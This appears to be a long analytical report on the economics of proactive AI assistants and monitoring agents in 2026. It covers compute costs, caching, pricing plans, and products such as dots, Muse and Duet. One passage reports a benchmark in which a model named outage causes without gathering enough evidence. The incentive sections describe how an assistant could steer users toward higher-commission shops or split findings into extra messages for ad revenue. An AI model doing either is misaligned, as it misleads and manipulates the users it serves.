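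Reports that are mostly correct can still overwhelm the people who receive them. Stenberg confirmed one of seven security reports in a single week, according to *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever to deal with the reports, though he thought their quality had never been higher.

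### Agents that investigate outages

An outage agent starts after an alert has gone off, and the harder task is usually finding the cause. AbdulAziz (2026) reports in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* that when engineers on one Microsoft product responded to the agent's diagnoses, 89% of their responses were positive. Customers who previewed AWS's agent reported that it found the right cause 94% of the time.

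Tests with known answers give lower figures. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Lyu (2026) recreated 754 faults in two applications and had eleven models investigate them. The best results were 78% on one application and 68% on the other. In about three cases out of ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting enough evidence to confirm it. An engineer who applied the fix at once in those cases would have been lucky, with no way to tell the answer from an equally confident wrong one.

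*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) suggests why engineers' satisfaction may be a poor measure of accuracy. Models given only a written incident report tended to repeat the symptom and add a vague cause. When users couldn't upload files, one model diagnosed a "backend service, API, or database" problem, but the real cause was a changed setting in the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Because the answer named the right symptom, a busy engineer might well rate it as helpful.

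The time savings are also hard to interpret. AbdulAziz says Azure App Service now contains the effects of an outage in 3 minutes, compared with an average of 40.5 hours when people worked alone. A difference that large probably means the two groups of incidents were not alike.

### Why businesses buy monitors

A buyer can describe a monitoring agent's job in a sentence and test it on old cases. AWS suggests giving its agent an incident from the past 30 days and comparing the result with what the team found. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) advises new customers to start with one service and one problem that they can recognise and measure, rather than asking the agent to manage everything.

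The cost of a missed or slow response is also much easier to estimate than the value of an unrequested recap before a meeting. Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, used AWS's agent to resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. For a shop that takes £6,000 an hour online, the 92 minutes saved would be worth £9,200 in sales.

Adoption figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. In March 2026, Microsoft was running more than 1,300 of its outage agents on its own services. By August it was using them across more than 3,000 services, where they had processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved up to half without human involvement. In April, however, AbdulAziz had counted only about 35,000 incidents handled autonomously in nine months. Either use grew extraordinarily fast or Microsoft changed what it counts. Microsoft also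 sells the product, so its own use is weak evidence of what other businesses will pay for.

Among the outside customers AWS names, Granola, which makes a note-taking app, has serious alarms start an investigation automatically, while T-Mobile was still running a pilot. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, used the agent more like an ordinary assistant. The company's monitoring had shown nothing significant, so the team pasted in a description of the problem and asked for help. AWS and Microsoft have added chat and custom reports to their agents, which suggests that customers want more than monitoring alone. No independent survey appears to compare how readily businesses buy monitors and open-ended assistants.

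Being able to verify an alert is most valuable to a buyer who also controls the repair. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. By 22 May, maintainers in the open-source campaign had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes flaws of any severity and many of the open-source reports were recent. Anthropic nevertheless attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that the businesses were repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

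## What background work costs to run

In 2026, AI companies were short of chips, and the usual discount for work that could wait was 50%. The common argument that overnight notes, memory rewrites and monitors cost almost nothing to run holds only when they use chips that would otherwise be idle.

### What an idle chip costs

People use assistants more during the day than at night, and a provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some of those chips are idle at other times. Demand varies less over the day for a company with users on several continents, since evening in California is morning in India.

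Suppose a provider needs 100 chips for twelve hours of the day and 40 for the other twelve. Sixty chips are then idle for half of each day, which is 30% of total capacity. Suppose also that a chip costs $2.00 an hour to own, counting the purchase, the building and the staff, and another $0.20 an hour in electricity when it is working. The provider pays the $2.00 whether or not the chip is working, so running a background job on an idle chip adds only $0.20 an hour. The full cost of an hour's work is $2.20, eleven times as much. That is close to the ratio of ten that Letta's researchers assumed.

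If another customer would pay $1.10 for the night-time hour, a provider that uses it for background work gives up that payment, so the hour effectively costs $1.10 and the ratio falls from eleven to two. If the other customer would pay the full $2.20, the ratio is one and the saving is gone. Once background work occupies all sixty idle chips, any more of it needs new chips, which the provider has to pay for in full.

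The large AI companies do not appear to publish their demand hour by hour, so outsiders cannot tell how many chips are idle at night. The rental market suggests that a spare chip can usually earn money. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, leases data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. According to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts in October that companies seeking computing power "hounded relentlessly" the firm and were renewing their contracts at higher prices. He thought it "not impossible" that new capacity would pay for itself within six months in 2027. Musk was promoting his own business to investors, but rivals were in fact renting from it. He was aiming to split SpaceX's capacity evenly between Grok and outside customers.

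A provider can also use quiet hours for its own research, since many experiments and some training, like memory rewrites, can wait until night. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reported in October in its *Data Insights* series of short analyses that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay.

Supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in November that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, doubling about every five and a half months, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Some individual products grew much faster for a while. Grok Bot, SpaceX's agent, doubled its paid weekly users to 800,000 between September and early October. A new product can double easily because it starts small, so this does not prove that total demand is outrunning supply. The companies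 nevertheless behaved as if they were short of computing capacity. Anthropic had signed purchase agreements worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and still named a failure to secure more as a major risk to its business, according to *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026).

### What providers charge for work that can wait

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell *batch processing*, in which a customer submits many requests together and accepts a delay. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on both input and output. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* offers the same discount and aims to finish within 24 hours. If a batch isn't finished by then, OpenAI cancels the remaining requests and charges for the completed ones. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, also offers shorter waits for four of its models, with 30% off for completion within two hours and 40% off within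 eight.

These discounts all depend on how long the customer will wait, not on the time of day, so the office manager's six o'clock mail summary costs the same per token as it would at noon. OpenAI came closest to a sale of spare capacity with Flex, a half-price service that replied more slowly and sometimes refused requests when capacity ran out. OpenAI's *Flex processing* shows developers how to set a fifteen-minute limit on waiting for a reply. OpenAI is winding Flex down and will not add new models to it.

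At real prices, background work takes more questions to break even than it does under Letta's assumption. In the earlier example, the break-even point was 12.5/t questions, where t is the price of an answer-time token divided by the price of an idle one.

| How the customer buys the idle work | How the customer buys the answers | t | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard price | Standard price | 1 | 12.5 questions |
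| Two-hour wait, 30% off | Standard price | 1.43 | 8.75 |
| Eight-hour wait, 40% off | Standard price | 1.67 | 7.5 |
| Batch, 50% off | Standard price | 2 | 6.25 |
| Batch, 50% off | Anthropic's fast mode, double price | 4 | 3.1 |
| Batch, 50% off | OpenAI's Ultrafast, triple price | 6 | 2.1 |

For most customers, then, a note has to be used for about seven questions before it saves money. If staff ask about only one contract in ten, the break-even point at t = 2 is 62.5 questions for each contract they ask about. The last two rows apply to customers who pay extra for speed. OpenAI plans to raise the price of Ultrafast to six times the standard price in March 2027, which would make t equal to 12 and lower the break-even point to just over one question. Letta's ratio of ten is therefore realistic for customers who would otherwise buy the fastest answers available, but not for those satisfied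 with ordinary ones.

Using a better model for the notes can cancel the batch discount. At batch rates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 at standard rates. If Fable writes the notes and Opus answers the questions, tokens cost the same for both tasks, so t is back to 1.

Many agents cannot use batch processing. Anthropic excludes its hosted agents from the discount because their sessions are interactive. An agent usually needs the result of one step before it can take the next, so ten steps run as successive batches could take ten days at OpenAI's 24-hour target, or twenty hours with the two-hour wait. A developer who wants the batch price for a note would do better to have the model write it in one go than revise it step by step.

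These are the prices customers pay, including any profit the provider makes. A company that runs its own assistant on its own chips bears only the underlying cost. That cost may be far below the list price when the chips would otherwise be idle, and close to it when a customer is waiting to rent them, because the company gives up the rental income.

### The bill for a check every half hour

A discount that requires waiting is little use to a monitor that has to notice things promptly. Suppose the office manager's assistant checks her open matters every 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default interval, and reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and recent mail each time. In a 30-day month, it makes 1,440 checks and reads 28.8 million input tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, that reading costs $115.20 a month, even if nothing happens.

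Most of those tokens are the same at every check. *Prompt caching* saves the model's processed version of a text so that a later request beginning with the same text can reuse it. On Opus 5.5, reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write to a five-minute cache and twice the normal price to write to a one-hour cache. Each read renews the cache for the same period.

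A five-minute cache always expires before the next half-hourly check, so the assistant pays to write the text to the cache 1,440 times and never reads from it. The bill rises to $144. With the one-hour cache, the assistant writes the text once and reads it at every later check, which lowers the bill to $5.92.

That last figure assumes that the context never changes, which is unrealistic for an agent that checks for new material. If 18,000 tokens stay the same and 2,000 are new each time, the month costs $16.84, with more than two-thirds of that going to the new text. The saving also depends on the order of the material. If a developer puts the latest mail at the top of the prompt, nothing below it can be read from the cache.

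A small model can do most of the reading instead. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If Haiku reads everything and passes one check in twenty to Opus, Haiku costs $2.88 and Opus costs $5.76.

| Method | Input bill for 30 days |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reads everything at full price | $115.20 |
| Opus 5.5 with a five-minute cache | $144.00 |
| Opus 5.5 with a one-hour cache, no new text | $5.92 |
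| Opus 5.5 with a one-hour cache, 2,000 new tokens per check | $16.84 |
| Haiku 5.5 reads everything, Opus 5.5 reads one check in twenty | $8.64 |
| Opus 5.5 runs only when a vendor writes, three times a day | $7.20 |
| Opus 5.5 checks once a day | $2.40 |

Haiku, the small model, can miss things, and Opus never receives what Haiku discards. Ordinary software is even cheaper when it can do the job, as the text comparison did in SentinelBench.

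An event trigger costs less than the half-hourly checks only if there are fewer than 48 events a day. If the manager's mail software starts a run for each message from a vendor, and three arrive a day, the bill is $7.20 a month. If it starts one for every message and she receives 100 a day, the month's 3,000 runs cost $240, about twice as much as the half-hourly checks. A busy inbox therefore needs a filter as well. If Haiku reads all 3,000 messages and Opus reads only the 90 from vendors, the total is $13.20.

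The cheapest change for this manager is to check less often. The vendor's email arrived two weeks before her new deadline, so a daily check would have found it in plenty of time. Work that can wait long enough for a batch discount can often run less frequently too, and cutting 48 checks a day to one saves far more than 50%.

With caching, the model's output makes up a larger share of the bill. A fixed 100-token acknowledgement at each check adds $2.88 a month on Opus 5.5. If the model instead generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning before concluding that nothing needs attention, the output costs $28.80 a month, more than all the reading in the cached case. The machine an agent runs on is a smaller expense if the hosting company charges only for active time. Anthropic's hosted agents cost $0.08 an hour while running and nothing while idle, so 1,440 one-minute checks add $1.92.

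Continuous listening costs much more than periodic checking. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for an active session with its GPT-Live voice models and $0.02 a minute for one on standby. A session kept on standby around the clock would cost $28.80 a day, or $864 over 30 days.

The price of rereading cached input has fallen faster than the price of ordinary input. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists cache reads at $1.00 per million tokens on Claude Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1, with ordinary input at $10 on both. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cache reads at $0.20 and ordinary input at $8. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the cost of a month of half-hourly cache reads fell by 80%, from $28.80 to $5.76, while the cost of a month without caching fell by only 20%. Developers who designed their monitors to use caching got most of the benefit.

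### Why always-on agents strain flat-rate plans

A customer who sets up a wasteful monitor pays for it under metered pricing, but the provider bears the cost under a flat-rate plan. Such a plan can work because light users offset heavy ones and even heavy users have to sleep. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) compares the dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a person might send in a day with the thousands of requests an autonomous coding agent can make.

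A small share of subscribers with always-on agents can make a fixed-price plan lose money. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month, a typical subscriber costs the provider $10, and one with an always-on agent costs $210. The provider breaks even when one subscriber in twenty has such an agent. At one in ten, it loses an average of $10 a month per subscriber. A low fixed price also attracts the people who would pay most if charged by usage, so the share of heavy users is likely to rise.

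Anthropic was the first of the large companies to act on this in 2026. Its target was OpenClaw, which many people had been running through a Claude subscription instead of paying by the token. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced on the evening of Friday 3 April that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools. The change took effect the next day. People could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid for the tokens. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes the company's email to subscribers, which offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and up to 30% off prepaid bundles.

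The Next Web (2026) reported that some bills rose by up to 50 times, which would turn a $20 plan into $1,000 a month. This maximum shows little about the typical OpenClaw user. It also compares two prices, so it overstates Anthropic's loss if metered prices include a profit. Still, a user whose tokens would sell for $1,000 almost certainly cost the company more than $20.

In May, Anthropic announced a compromise in which subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools. Zed, a company whose code editor can run Claude's coding agent, told its users that the credit would start on 15 June and be $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Once the credit ran out, use would continue at metered rates if the subscriber had allowed it, and otherwise stop until the next month. In effect this was metered pricing with a prepaid allowance. At the later price of Opus 5.5, a $20 credit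 would cover 250 of the uncached half-hourly checks, or a little over five days. With a one-hour cache, it would cover the whole month.

Many customers reacted angrily, and some said they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI encouraged the switch by offering new business customers two free months. Axios expected every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually because they all faced the same costs. It noted that Anthropic had felt the pressure early because programmers with agents preferred its models. Metering did not eliminate the expense, and by then ServiceNow and Uber had already spent their AI token budgets for the whole year.

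In September, demand for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while it added capacity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). It had expanded its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would halve the usage included in the $200 plan from 30 October, and it introduced a $500 plan (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). Both measures affected all heavy use of ChatGPT, including long jobs that people had asked for, so they are evidence of a general shortage of capacity, not specifically of the cost of unrequested work.

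SpaceX's difficulty involved agents more directly. On 1 November, a Grok Bot user whose allowance had run out four days early asked Musk to reset it. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'* reports that users called the reduction a "rug pull". Two weeks earlier, Musk had told analysts that people were using the product more each week. Heavier use brings in more revenue under metered pricing, but under a fixed price it raises costs without necessarily raising revenue.

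### Why dots reached Pro subscribers first

OpenAI controlled the cost of dots by starting with people on its more expensive plans. Altman told Ortiz that dots were limited to Pro subscribers both because of the computing power they need and because the limit would help OpenAI and its users learn what people did with them. Usage also affects cost, and until people had used dots for some weeks, OpenAI could only guess how many tasks each one would take on.

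Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, described dots in early November as "on the compute heavy side". Each dot has its own cloud computer, and at launch every task ran on GPT-6 Astra. Fry said releasing dots to the general public would require a breakthrough in efficiency, which he expected. On 3 November, OpenAI announced software that sends suitable tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, whose list price per token is a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. Two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, followed about two weeks later.

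When OpenAI added Plus subscribers on 2 December, it said the breakthrough had arrived. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company cited using cheaper models for some tasks and new models that need fewer output tokens for demanding ones. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks in LifeVal, its own test of errands such as ordering groceries and booking classes.

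List prices help explain that figure. Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra per token of ordinary input or output. If OpenAI measured cost at list prices, Sol would need only about 29% fewer tokens to bring the cost down from a fifth to a seventh. The actual reduction in tokens may be smaller, because cached input on Sol costs a tenth as much as on GPT-6 Astra, and an agent constantly rereads the same material. Lower token prices therefore account for most of the saving on this measure, and possibly all of it, with any remainder coming from the use of fewer tokens.

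The average cost of a dot has probably fallen by less than the test suggests, since some tasks still need a larger model. If nine-tenths of the work goes to Sol at a seventh of the old cost, and the rest goes to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose tokens cost 20% less than its predecessor's, the average is about a fifth of the old cost (0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21). Plus also costs a fifth as much as the cheapest Pro plan. On these assumptions, if Plus subscribers gave their dots as much work as Pro subscribers did, OpenAI would spend about the same share of each subscription on dots as it did in September.

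Users may give dots more tasks as each task becomes cheaper to run. Fry described a "background mode" meant to make dots constantly available, and if a dot does five times as many tasks at a fifth of the cost per task, OpenAI saves nothing. Meta has the same problem on a larger scale with its assistant, Muse, which attracted 10 million users within about six weeks of its September launch. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that Muse was costly to run and that the company expected to make it ten times as efficient within a year.

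## Proactive assistants on sale and how they earn money

By December 2026, people in the United States could get a proactive assistant free from Meta or with a $20 subscription from OpenAI. Neither company charges separately for work the user didn't request. The provider pays for the computing and has to recover the cost through renewals, upgrades, purchases or data. Each of these gives it a reason to favour some kinds of unrequested work over others.

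### The main products

| | Dots (OpenAI) | Muse (Meta) | Duet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2026 | 29 September | 8 September | 21 October, by waitlist |
| Work it does unasked | Reads connected apps, reports findings and prepares next steps | Makes suggestions based on earlier conversations | Sends a morning brief, then a message when something needs attention |
| Asks before | Payments, bookings, signing in to a website | Purchases, sending messages | Payments, sending messages, signing documents, deleting content |
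| Monthly price | Part of Plus ($20) and Pro ($100, $200 or $500) | Free, $20 or $100 | Part of Claude's Pro and Max plans |

A dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its owner. While the owner is doing something else, it reads the connected apps to look for ways to help, which OpenAI calls *proactive research*. It uses read-only tools for this, which can open an email or a file but can't send, change or delete anything. A dot could therefore tell the office manager about her new deadline by morning, but it would need a different tool to move her reminder.

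*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The read-only limit applies to a dot's research, not to everything it does between conversations. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) notes that dots also run scheduled checks. Owners can write "Custom Rules" about what their dot may do alone, a feature OpenAI introduced in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

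Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. The owner approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI requires owners to carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as transferring money or changing a password.

Businesses can have dots too. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, large organisations got them by default on 18 November unless an administrator opted out. These organisations pay nothing extra until 13 January, and Ortiz thinks OpenAI hopes they will depend on their dots by then.

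Muse also runs on its own machine in the provider's cloud, with a browser the user can watch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists its prices, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that most people should be able to do what they need on the free tier. Users connect services one at a time, and the technology site tbreak lists email, calendars, health and fitness, smart-home devices, shopping and music among them. Muse can then make unprompted suggestions, such as a shopping list based on a saved recipe. Users can set how proactive it should be, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

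Muse pays through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. For shops that don't accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use card that works only for the purchase the user approved. The Paypers reports that Link's protections for Muse purchases cover lost or damaged goods, returns and later price drops.

Anthropic built Duet for professionals and owners of small businesses. According to *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), it sends a short brief each morning and, after that, messages only when something needs the user's attention. The product page, *Claude Duet*, gives the example of an owner of a chain of cafés. Overnight, Duet has summarised a customer's changes to a $410,000 renewal, drafted refunds for 27 wrong deliveries and filled in a county health-permit form. The owner only has to approve the $640 fee.

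Duet has more than 6,000 connectors and plugins. It checks accounts at intervals, so an urgent email may wait for the next check. Anthropic forbids it to trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user approves, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). Users can't yet watch or take over its browser.

Google has been more tentative. In December 2025 it began testing CC, an agent that emails users a morning summary drawn from their Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Its newer assistant, Gemini Spark, was still in testing when Siegler wrote about it and the startup Instinct in October 2026.

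### What one more run earns

Suppose an assistant is idle tonight and could do one more task that nobody has requested. Let c be the computing cost of the run. The provider's gain depends on how it charges.

| Source of income | Provider's gain from one more run | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate plan | rL − c | r: rise in the probability that the customer renews; L: future profit from a customer who does |
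| Metered pricing | P − c | P: price of the tokens used |
| Commission | qkS − c | q: probability that the run leads to a purchase; k: commission rate; S: amount spent |
| Advertising | va − c | v: number of advertisements viewed; a: payment for each view |

None of the four expressions includes the user's benefit. That benefit influences the provider only by changing one of the terms, and the change may be very small.

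### Flat-rate plans reward work that customers notice

Dots come with a subscription, so OpenAI earns nothing directly when a dot reads another contract. OpenAI gains only if the extra work makes the customer more likely to stay.

Suppose an overnight check of all the office manager's contracts costs the provider ten cents and has a one in 200 chance of finding a mistake worth $1,000 to her firm. The check is then worth $5 to the firm on average, or fifty times its cost. Suppose also that finding such a mistake makes the customer 20 percentage points more likely to renew, and that a renewal brings the provider $60 in future profit. The provider then gains an average of $12 from each mistake found, or six cents per check, so it loses four cents on a check that any sensible customer would want.

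The other 199 customers never learn that the check took place unless the provider sends them a message saying that their contracts are in order. If the message costs one cent to send and raises the chance of renewal by 0.05 percentage points, it brings in three cents. If the customer's time is worth $30 an hour and she spends half a minute on the message, reading it uses 25 cents' worth of her time. Flat rates can therefore lead providers to do too little work that customers don't see and to send too many reports about it.

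Messages can also irritate customers into leaving, in which case r is negative and the provider should stay silent. Anthropic seems to expect this, since it advertises Duet as an assistant that goes quiet after the morning brief. Providers can test on their own customers whether a quieter assistant sells better.

Benefits to anyone other than the subscriber count for even less. Reynar imagines an agency with 40 employees whose software vendor moves a renewal from 1 December to 1 November. The office manager's dot may well find the email and tell her. But the operations lead, who meant to cancel some licences in November, and the finance lead, who put the bill in December's budget, hear about it only if she tells them. Reynar has an interest in making this point, since he sells a rival product that shares such news with a whole team, but a company selling a personal assistant to one person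 does have little reason to make it help her colleagues. OpenAI is piloting "specialist dots", which have their own credentials and which a company sets up to do a defined job such as procurement.

### Metered pricing pays for every check

Under metered pricing, the provider earns its margin on each run whether or not the run was useful. At full price, the half-hourly checks described earlier cost the office manager $115.20 a month, while a daily check, which would have been enough for her, costs $2.40. If the provider keeps 40% of the price, it earns $46.08 a month from the half-hourly checks and $0.96 from the daily check.

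Customers usually choose how often a metered agent runs and can see the bill, so the incentive to increase usage operates mostly through default settings and models that write more than they need to. But a wasteful default doesn't prove that someone profits from it, since the open-source OpenClaw also woke its agent every half hour by default.

The unit a provider uses to measure usage also matters. OpenAI's older ChatGPT agent had a monthly limit of 40 messages on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro, and OpenAI counted only requests that the user started. Business customers on flexible pricing paid 30 credits per message. Under those rules, unrequested work would have been free to the user while still costing the provider money, so an assistant that starts its own work needs some other limit.

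Anthropic counts Duet's usage against the same allowance as everything else a subscriber does with Claude. EconoTimes points out that background monitoring can therefore use up a plan's allowance sooner. If a customer always reaches the limit, monitoring reduces the amount of requested work she can get done, and may add nothing to Anthropic's costs because it replaces that work.

The subscriber might also upgrade. If monitoring led one in fifty subscribers to move from a $20 plan to a $100 plan, the provider would take in an extra $1.60 a month, averaged across all subscribers. This is close to metered pricing, but the customer sees no price for each run and has to work out what used up her allowance.

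### Commission pays for purchases

Meta has said it plans to take a share of the purchases people make through Muse. Commissions like this can fund a free assistant, but the company earns them only when a user buys something. It makes money when the assistant helps her find a product she wanted, and none when the best advice is to keep her old printer and she follows it.

Commission can make a suggestion profitable for the provider even when it leaves the user worse off on average. Suppose that suggesting a $60 grocery order is worth $5 to a user who wants the groceries and wastes 40 cents' worth of time for one who doesn't. By the break-even rule given earlier, the assistant should make the suggestion only if the probability that the user wants the groceries is above 0.40/(5 + 0.40), or about 7.4%. With a 3% commission, the provider earns $1.80 from each order, so if a message costs it one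 cent, it profits on average whenever the probability of an order is above about 0.6%. At a probability of 2%, the provider makes between two and three cents per message on average, while the user loses 29 cents.

Commissions can also influence where people shop. Suppose one shop sells a coffee machine for $100 and pays a 2% commission, while another charges $110 and pays 8%. The provider earns $2.00 from the first and $8.80 from the second. Steering the user to the second shop earns the provider $6.80 more and costs her an extra $10. She would still have to approve the purchase, and Stripe's single-use card would stop the assistant from spending more than she approved, but she wouldn't learn about the cheaper shop from either safeguard.

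Some of the most useful unrequested work reduces the customer's spending. OpenAI advertises dots that notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. The $300 television refund described earlier would cover fifteen months of Plus, giving the customer a strong reason to keep subscribing. A provider that relies on commission earns nothing for finding the lower price, and if the refund reduces the recorded sale, a provider on a 3% commission has to return $9. Link's cover for price drops works against this incentive by giving Muse's users a way to recover some of the money.

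### Advertising pays for attention

Advertising also rewards providers for contacting users more often, even if the users buy nothing. Suppose an advertiser pays the provider two cents each time a user opens a message, and the assistant has five findings to report. The provider earns two cents if the assistant sends one morning summary, or ten cents if it sends five separate messages. If the user values the attention lost to each of the four extra interruptions at 40 cents, she loses $1.60 worth of attention while the provider earns another eight cents.

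A provider that relies on advertising earns nothing from work that users never see on screen. It would therefore earn less from an assistant that silently fixed a calendar clash than from one that announced the clash and waited for the user to open the app. Meta gets most of its revenue from advertising, so it knows this business well, but commission would at least pay it more for suggestions that users act on than for ones they only see.

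### People who do not know what to ask

A better reason for providers to start the exchange is that many people don't know what to ask for. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo wrote as OpenAI's head of applications that people using a chat window still have to understand what the AI can do and give it specific instructions. She was introducing Pulse, a September 2025 feature that prepared a daily set of personal updates. In Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), she compared Pulse to the personal assistants that only wealthy people could afford.

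The argument is good because someone who has never thought of giving an AI her internet bills won't ask it to check them. An assistant that checks them anyway may show her a use for the product that she would not have found alone.

Customers who don't know what to ask an assistant are the most likely to cancel, since they get little from their subscription. A provider that charges a flat rate keeps more revenue by helping them, so its interests and theirs mostly agree. But these customers are also poorly placed to judge whether a suggestion was the best one available, which makes them the easiest to steer when the provider earns a commission.

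### What the assistant learns

An assistant that looks for ways to help has to read far more than one that answers questions, because most emails contain nothing worth reporting. Each app the user connects makes a useful discovery more likely. It also gives the provider data that may be valuable for training models, even if the user gets nothing from connecting it.

Meta charges developers less for its Muse Spark 1.3 model if they let it train on their data. The model costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens if the data stays private, and $0.10 and $0.20 if Meta can train on it. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology pricing, treats the difference as the market price of prompt data and puts it at $1.24 per million tokens. At the input rates, the 28.8 million tokens that a half-hourly monitor processes in a month would cost $36.00 if the data stays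 private and $2.88 if Meta can train on it.

That difference of $33.12 probably exaggerates what the data is worth to Meta, because low prices also draw developers away from other companies and most of what a monitor reads is repeated text. The discount still makes wasteful monitoring much cheaper for developers who accept it. A company that wants varied data about everyday life would also get more from an agent that looks into everything than from one that waits for instructions.

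On personal ChatGPT plans, one setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's conversations. Xcelcor notes that the same setting covers the actions a dot takes and data from connected apps. Someone who chose the setting while using ChatGPT to rewrite letters may want to review it before connecting an inbox.

### Why leaving gets harder

Stored memory helps providers keep customers even when they don't use it for training. A new dot starts with the user's ChatGPT memories, and Duet has the user's Claude memory, skills and apps from the first message. Existing customers therefore get a better start with their current provider than with a rival, and this advantage grows as the assistant learns more.

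Suppose a rival assistant would save a user twenty more minutes a month, but switching would take her five hours to reconnect her apps, set the permissions again and correct the new assistant's mistakes. She would need fifteen months to recover that time, so her current provider can keep her even if its assistant is somewhat worse. If she could transfer the information stored in her old assistant and cut the work to one hour, she would recover the time in three months.

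A run that adds to memory can therefore be worth something to the provider even if the user never looks at the result. It raises r in the flat-rate formula by making it more trouble for her to leave, which doesn't benefit her.

Dots make this harder to avoid than ChatGPT does. Users can't view, edit or delete a dot's individual memories, according to the OpenAI help pages that Xcelcor quotes. They therefore can't copy those memories out. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops it and the dot from sharing memories, but the dot keeps the ones it already has. Claude's visible list of topics and its import feature lower this barrier a little.

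The barrier to switching assistants may be lower than it looks, because much of what an assistant knows comes from email, calendars and files that remain available after a switch. A new agent could read the same inbox in one night, but it couldn't recover the corrections the user made in conversation or the rules she worked out about when to interrupt her, which may have taken months to develop.

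### How much people want this

Meta reported 10 million Muse users within about six weeks, the largest sign of demand, but many of them may have come for a free assistant that books travel on request. The total doesn't show how many came back or how many acted on a suggestion they hadn't asked for. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* called both Muse and dots "already popular with consumers".

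Ortiz's experience is more specific to unrequested work. She was a sceptic who had rarely found agents useful, but she set up a dot on a whim. Without giving it anything else to do, she began to get notifications about things it had noticed, some of which amazed her. She is one technology reporter and had used the feature for two months at most, but she was reviewing the unrequested work that distinguishes these products from a chatbot.

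Reactions were cooler when Pulse appeared. VentureBeat reported that some people questioned why they needed it and whether it would distract them, and Axios recalled how much people disliked Clippy, Microsoft's talking paperclip. The assistants of 2026 can do much more than Pulse could, so those doubts are weak evidence about whether people want an agent that finds a missing invoice.

Prices would be better evidence than praise, but the three companies bundle their assistants with other services, so their prices don't show what customers would pay for unrequested work alone. OpenAI has more informative data from late September until 2 December, when individuals who wanted a dot needed a Pro plan, which cost at least $80 a month more than Plus. The number of people who upgraded to get a dot, and the number who stayed on Pro once Plus included dots, would show how much the feature is worth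 to its keenest users. However, some of those people would have wanted a dot for long tasks that they assigned to it.

Waitlists are poor evidence of strong demand, because a company short of chips can have one even for a product of modest appeal. Claude Duet still had a waitlist on 31 October, according to *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (Bonifacic, 2026).

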